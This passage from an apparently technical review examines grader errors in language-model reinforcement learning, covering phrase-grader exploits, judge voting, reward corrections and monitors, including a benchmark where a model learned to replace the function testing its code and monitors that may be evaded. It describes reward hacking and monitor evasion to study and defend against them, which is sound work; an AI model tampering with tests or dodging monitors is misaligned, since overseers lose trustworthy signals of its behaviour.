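| Oracle reward at t = 0, 3 and 6 | 0.10, 0.66, 0.97 | 0.10, 0.53, 0.68 |
| Training reward minus oracle reward at t = 0, 3 and 6 | 0.045, 0.017, 0.001 | 0.045, 0.24, 0.31 |
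| Share of rewarded responses that are wrong, at t = 0 and 6 | 31%, 0.2% | 31%, 31% |

Both graders start with J = 0.95. The phrase grader would look better in a self-consistency test, even though it is the one that causes harm. The last row matters to reviewers who read only rewarded responses. Under the phrase grader, the share of these responses that are wrong stays flat, as it did with the weak MBPP tests, and a share that does not fall is already a bad sign.

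On tasks that the policy cannot solve, the phrase grader's reward rises towards 1 while the oracle reward stays at zero. A rising training reward with a flat oracle reward is the clearest warning of an exploit. False negatives can hide an exploit because they lower the training reward relative to the oracle reward, so the developer should measure the false positive and false negative rates separately.

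By t = 3, fifty wrong responses are enough to tell the graders apart, because the coin grader passes two or three of them and the phrase grader about 26. Catching the exploit early takes a larger sample, because the developer needs more than 400 wrong responses from each date to reliably detect a rise in the pass rate from 5% to 10%.

The trusted grader may also have flaws that the policy can trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against judges that reason before answering produced responses that also fooled the stronger reference judge. They also report a check that needs no trusted grader. In the experiments with planted judge preferences, an auditing agent with no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge's preferences.

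### Votes and extra rollouts

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, independently on each run, so J = 0.6. The majority of three runs is wrong 10.4% of the time, which raises J to 0.79, and the majority of nine is wrong 2.0% of the time, which raises it to 0.96. By the 1/J² rule, a policy needs 2.8 times as many rollouts as with a perfect grader if each is graded once, 1.6 times as many with three votes, and 1.1 times as many with nine. Using three votes costs less than running the extra rollouts with single verdicts if one grading costs less than about 0.6 times as much as one rollout.

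Voting can make a recurring flaw worse. If a judge accepts a stock phrase 80% of the time, the majority of nine verdicts accepts it 98% of the time, while a phrase accepted 30% of the time drops to 10%. Voting raises acceptance rates that are already above one half and lowers those below it, so it strengthens strong flaws and suppresses weak ones. Zhao and colleagues saw this effect in a real judge when they took the majority of five verdicts. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the keyword "python" only 80% of the time, it no longer caused a full collapse, but a majority vote could undo that protection.

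Extra rollouts of one task help only up to a limit when the grader's errors are tied to that task. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* reports a within-group correlation of 0.53, at which going from eight rollouts to 64 would raise the number of effectively independent ones only from 1.7 to 1.9. The correlation was 0.52 for the first 2,000 problems and 0.53 for all 24,998, so a small sample doesn't explain it, though differences in difficulty may explain much of it. New tasks avoid this limit if they don't share the error.

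Different judges seem to offer the independence that repeated runs of one judge lack. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The effective number of votes is therefore

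9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

and no panel with this correlation can exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the judges already provided 1.96.

The majority vote of the nine judges matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges made the same kinds of error but independently of one another, the majority vote matched the human majority on about 94% of items. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and about 29 of those labels were wrong. Independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong label. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

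Some of this agreement could come from hard items that mislead every judge. Kohli accounted for this by simulating easy, medium and hard items separately, and shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap. Finer divisions by difficulty explained more of it, but never most. Sentence pairs on which people disagree are an odd test of correctness, since nine models may share a defensible reading that the human majority rejected. But the effective number was just as low, 2.0, when the judges chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a grader does in training.

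These errors occurred on ordinary items, so the result is weak evidence of how many judges a given exploit would fool. A panel could still reject a phrase that fools only one or two of its members. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that models the judges' shared errors and neutralised two such phrases, but nobody has yet trained a policy against either kind of panel.

### Correcting the update

If a developer knows the two error rates, arithmetic can undo random errors on average. Cai and colleagues derive two corrections. The backward correction replaces the grader's reward r with

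r̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong response passes 10% of the time and averages 0, so both averages equal the oracle rewards.

The forward correction multiplies each response's gradient by a weight:

w = b for a pass, w = b − 1 for a fail

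In the example, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. They average zero for correct responses and −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. The update therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and correct ones become more likely because probabilities must add up to 1. This version needs only the false-negative rate, and it avoids dividing by J, which would magnify noise when J is small.

To estimate the false-negative rate b during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the responses the checker rejected. Suppose the checker passes 100 responses and rejects 400, and the model overturns 3 of 40 sampled rejections. Then about 30 of the 400 rejections were mistaken, and b is roughly 30/130, or 23%. This assumes that the checker's passes are all correct.

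Both corrections only shift and rescale the rewards. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel them, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

They tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker. The scores are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

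| Model | Checker alone | Checker, with a model rechecking rejections | Same second opinions, with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The gains over the checker alone are 1.4 to 2.4 points. In a harsher test, the researchers injected false positives at a rate of 20% and false negatives at 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Without correction, the smaller Qwen model's score fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after it. With the two corrections, it scored 31.2 and 31.9.

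It is not obvious why the corrections help this much, since they add no information about which verdicts were wrong. Egashira and colleagues regard them as effectively a change of learning rate. That change matters more when training includes a KL penalty, because random errors weaken the reward relative to the penalty and dividing by J restores the balance. The forward version also produces an update from groups in which every response fails, because it gives each response a weight of −0.8, which pushes its probability down. This may account for some of the gains.

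Both corrections failed against wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as the answer keys for half of their mathematics problems and gave the forward correction the true noise rates. Neither it nor any of four other modified algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean keys. When the errors were human mistakes in database queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below clean training and did not consistently improve on plain GRPO.

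Both corrections only shift and rescale rewards, so within a group every pass stays ahead of every fail. On a task with a wrong key, the rewarded mistake therefore still ranks above the right answer. The error rates are averages over all tasks, so they can't be used to identify which half of the keys is wrong. The correction fails on the phrase grader for a different reason. A response containing the phrase passes just as a correct answer does, so both receive the same corrected reward.

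Cai and colleagues describe this limit in their appendix. If wrong responses that pass have something in common, the expected update includes the covariance between the weight and the gradient's direction, and knowing the average error rates isn't enough to remove that term. Their format-dependent test set each verdict by hashing the question's source, the answer key and the full text of the response. The same text always got the same verdict, but a slightly different text got a fresh one, so the policy had nothing to learn except the format. That may be why the corrections still worked even though the errors were technically repeatable.

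### Borrowing a perfect grader

Egashira and colleagues tried to remedy systematic errors by replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one on some steps of training on arithmetic. With the perfect grader on every tenth step, flaws that had caused a plateau mostly caused only a delay. The flaw that had caused a collapse still caused one, slightly later, and preventing it took the perfect grader on every second step.

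Averaging cannot explain the success on plateaus. Under random errors with J = 0.7, a perfect grader on every tenth step would raise the average J only to 0.73. Here the false-positive rate on the faulty steps still rose to 1 in most cases. The policy learned to produce the trigger and solve the problem in the same response. Every response then passed the faulty grader, so those steps no longer changed the policy. All further learning came from the perfect grader, which was used on a tenth of the steps.

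A collapse is harder to stop because the trigger comes with wrong answers. The nine steps in ten that use the faulty grader push the policy away from correct work. The perfect grader can reinforce only the correct responses that are left, and soon most groups contain none.

The remedy requires trusted grading. At 256 rollouts per step over 500 steps, using it on every tenth step takes 12,800 perfect verdicts, and using it on every second step takes 64,000. The remedy also leaves the trigger in place, which is harmless when the trigger is a polite opening word but would be harmful if it were an attempt to tamper with the tests.

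### Monitors for exploits

A monitor looks for the exploit and leaves the grader unchanged. The most direct comparison is *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark in which Qwen3-4B learned programming in an environment whose flaw let a program replace the function meant to test it. The model almost never tried this before training, but it learned to do so in every run without protection.

The benchmark compared penalizing flagged rollouts, which subtracts reward from them, with screening, which leaves them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, both nearly eliminated the exploit, and the models became at least as good at programming as one trained without the flaw. Less accurate monitors often still prevented the exploit, but programming ability suffered more as accuracy fell. Penalties stopped exploitation more reliably, while screening reduced programming ability less at the same monitor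 accuracy. Results varied widely between random seeds, and most runs ended with either no exploitation or a lot of it.

The growth equation accounts for much of this. Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of exploits and, at random, 10% of honest responses, and that the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer. An exploit then earns 0.1 on average, a correct answer 0.9 and an ordinary wrong answer −0.1. The exploit still earns more than an ordinary wrong answer, so it spreads until more than about 20% of responses are correct. The penalty must be at least 1/J times the reward, where J is now the monitor's, to make the exploit no better than an ordinary wrong answer. That is 1.25 times the reward here and 2.5 times for a monitor that is right only 70% of the time. Under screening, the one exploit in ten that the monitor misses keeps its full reward, so the exploit spreads more slowly but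 its share never falls.

A larger penalty also applies to honest responses that the monitor flags by mistake, which is one reason the model loses ability. The model receives a single score for a whole program, and that score doesn't identify which part caused the penalty.

Like graders, monitors make both random and systematic errors. In the benchmark, a monitor that read the model's internal activity, combined with a penalty, did better than a nominally more accurate monitor whose verdicts were flipped at random. A language model serving as monitor was much less accurate on the policy's outputs during training than on the examples used to design it. In runs where exploitation broke out, the monitors became even less accurate as training went on. The policy may have been learning to avoid them, but there were too few such runs to be sure. Some of the behaviour persisted even with perfect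 screening, because the monitor did not flag programs that replaced the test function and also solved the problem. Such programs also persisted when training alternated between the flawed grader and a perfect one.

In the benchmark, the researchers also tried training with a prompt that invites the exploit, then removing the prompt for testing. This gave modest and unreliable protection.

Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives in reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

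### What each remedy costs as environments multiply

Some remedies take about as much work to set up for 10,000 environments as for 1,000. The gradient corrections need one or two error rates for the whole collection and a sample of second opinions. Retraining a judge repairs every environment it grades. A monitor has to be designed only once, though it must check each rollout. Extra rollouts and votes need no design work, only compute in proportion to the training.

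Errors confined to single environments need repairing one at a time, as Zhu and Kang did with their database queries. Automation makes each repair cheaper, but every flawed task still needs its own. Gupta and Joshi report that a loop that ran each proposed test before accepting it repaired nine of Rajan's 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60, or 40 cents per repair. The flawed tasks also have to be found first. The audit that samples 16 solutions per task would need 160,000 rollouts for 10,000 tasks, two thirds of the 240,000 that three training passes with groups of eight would use.

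Using a perfect grader on every tenth training step falls between the two. The number of trusted verdicts depends on the length of training, but each new kind of task needs its own trusted grader. Arithmetic already has one. For a generated terminal task, the developer would have to write the careful test suite they had skipped to save money.

When a remedy such as a monitor covers the whole collection of environments, its mistakes are shared across them too. A policy that finds a kind of exploit the monitor doesn't recognise can use it in every environment where the grader allows it.
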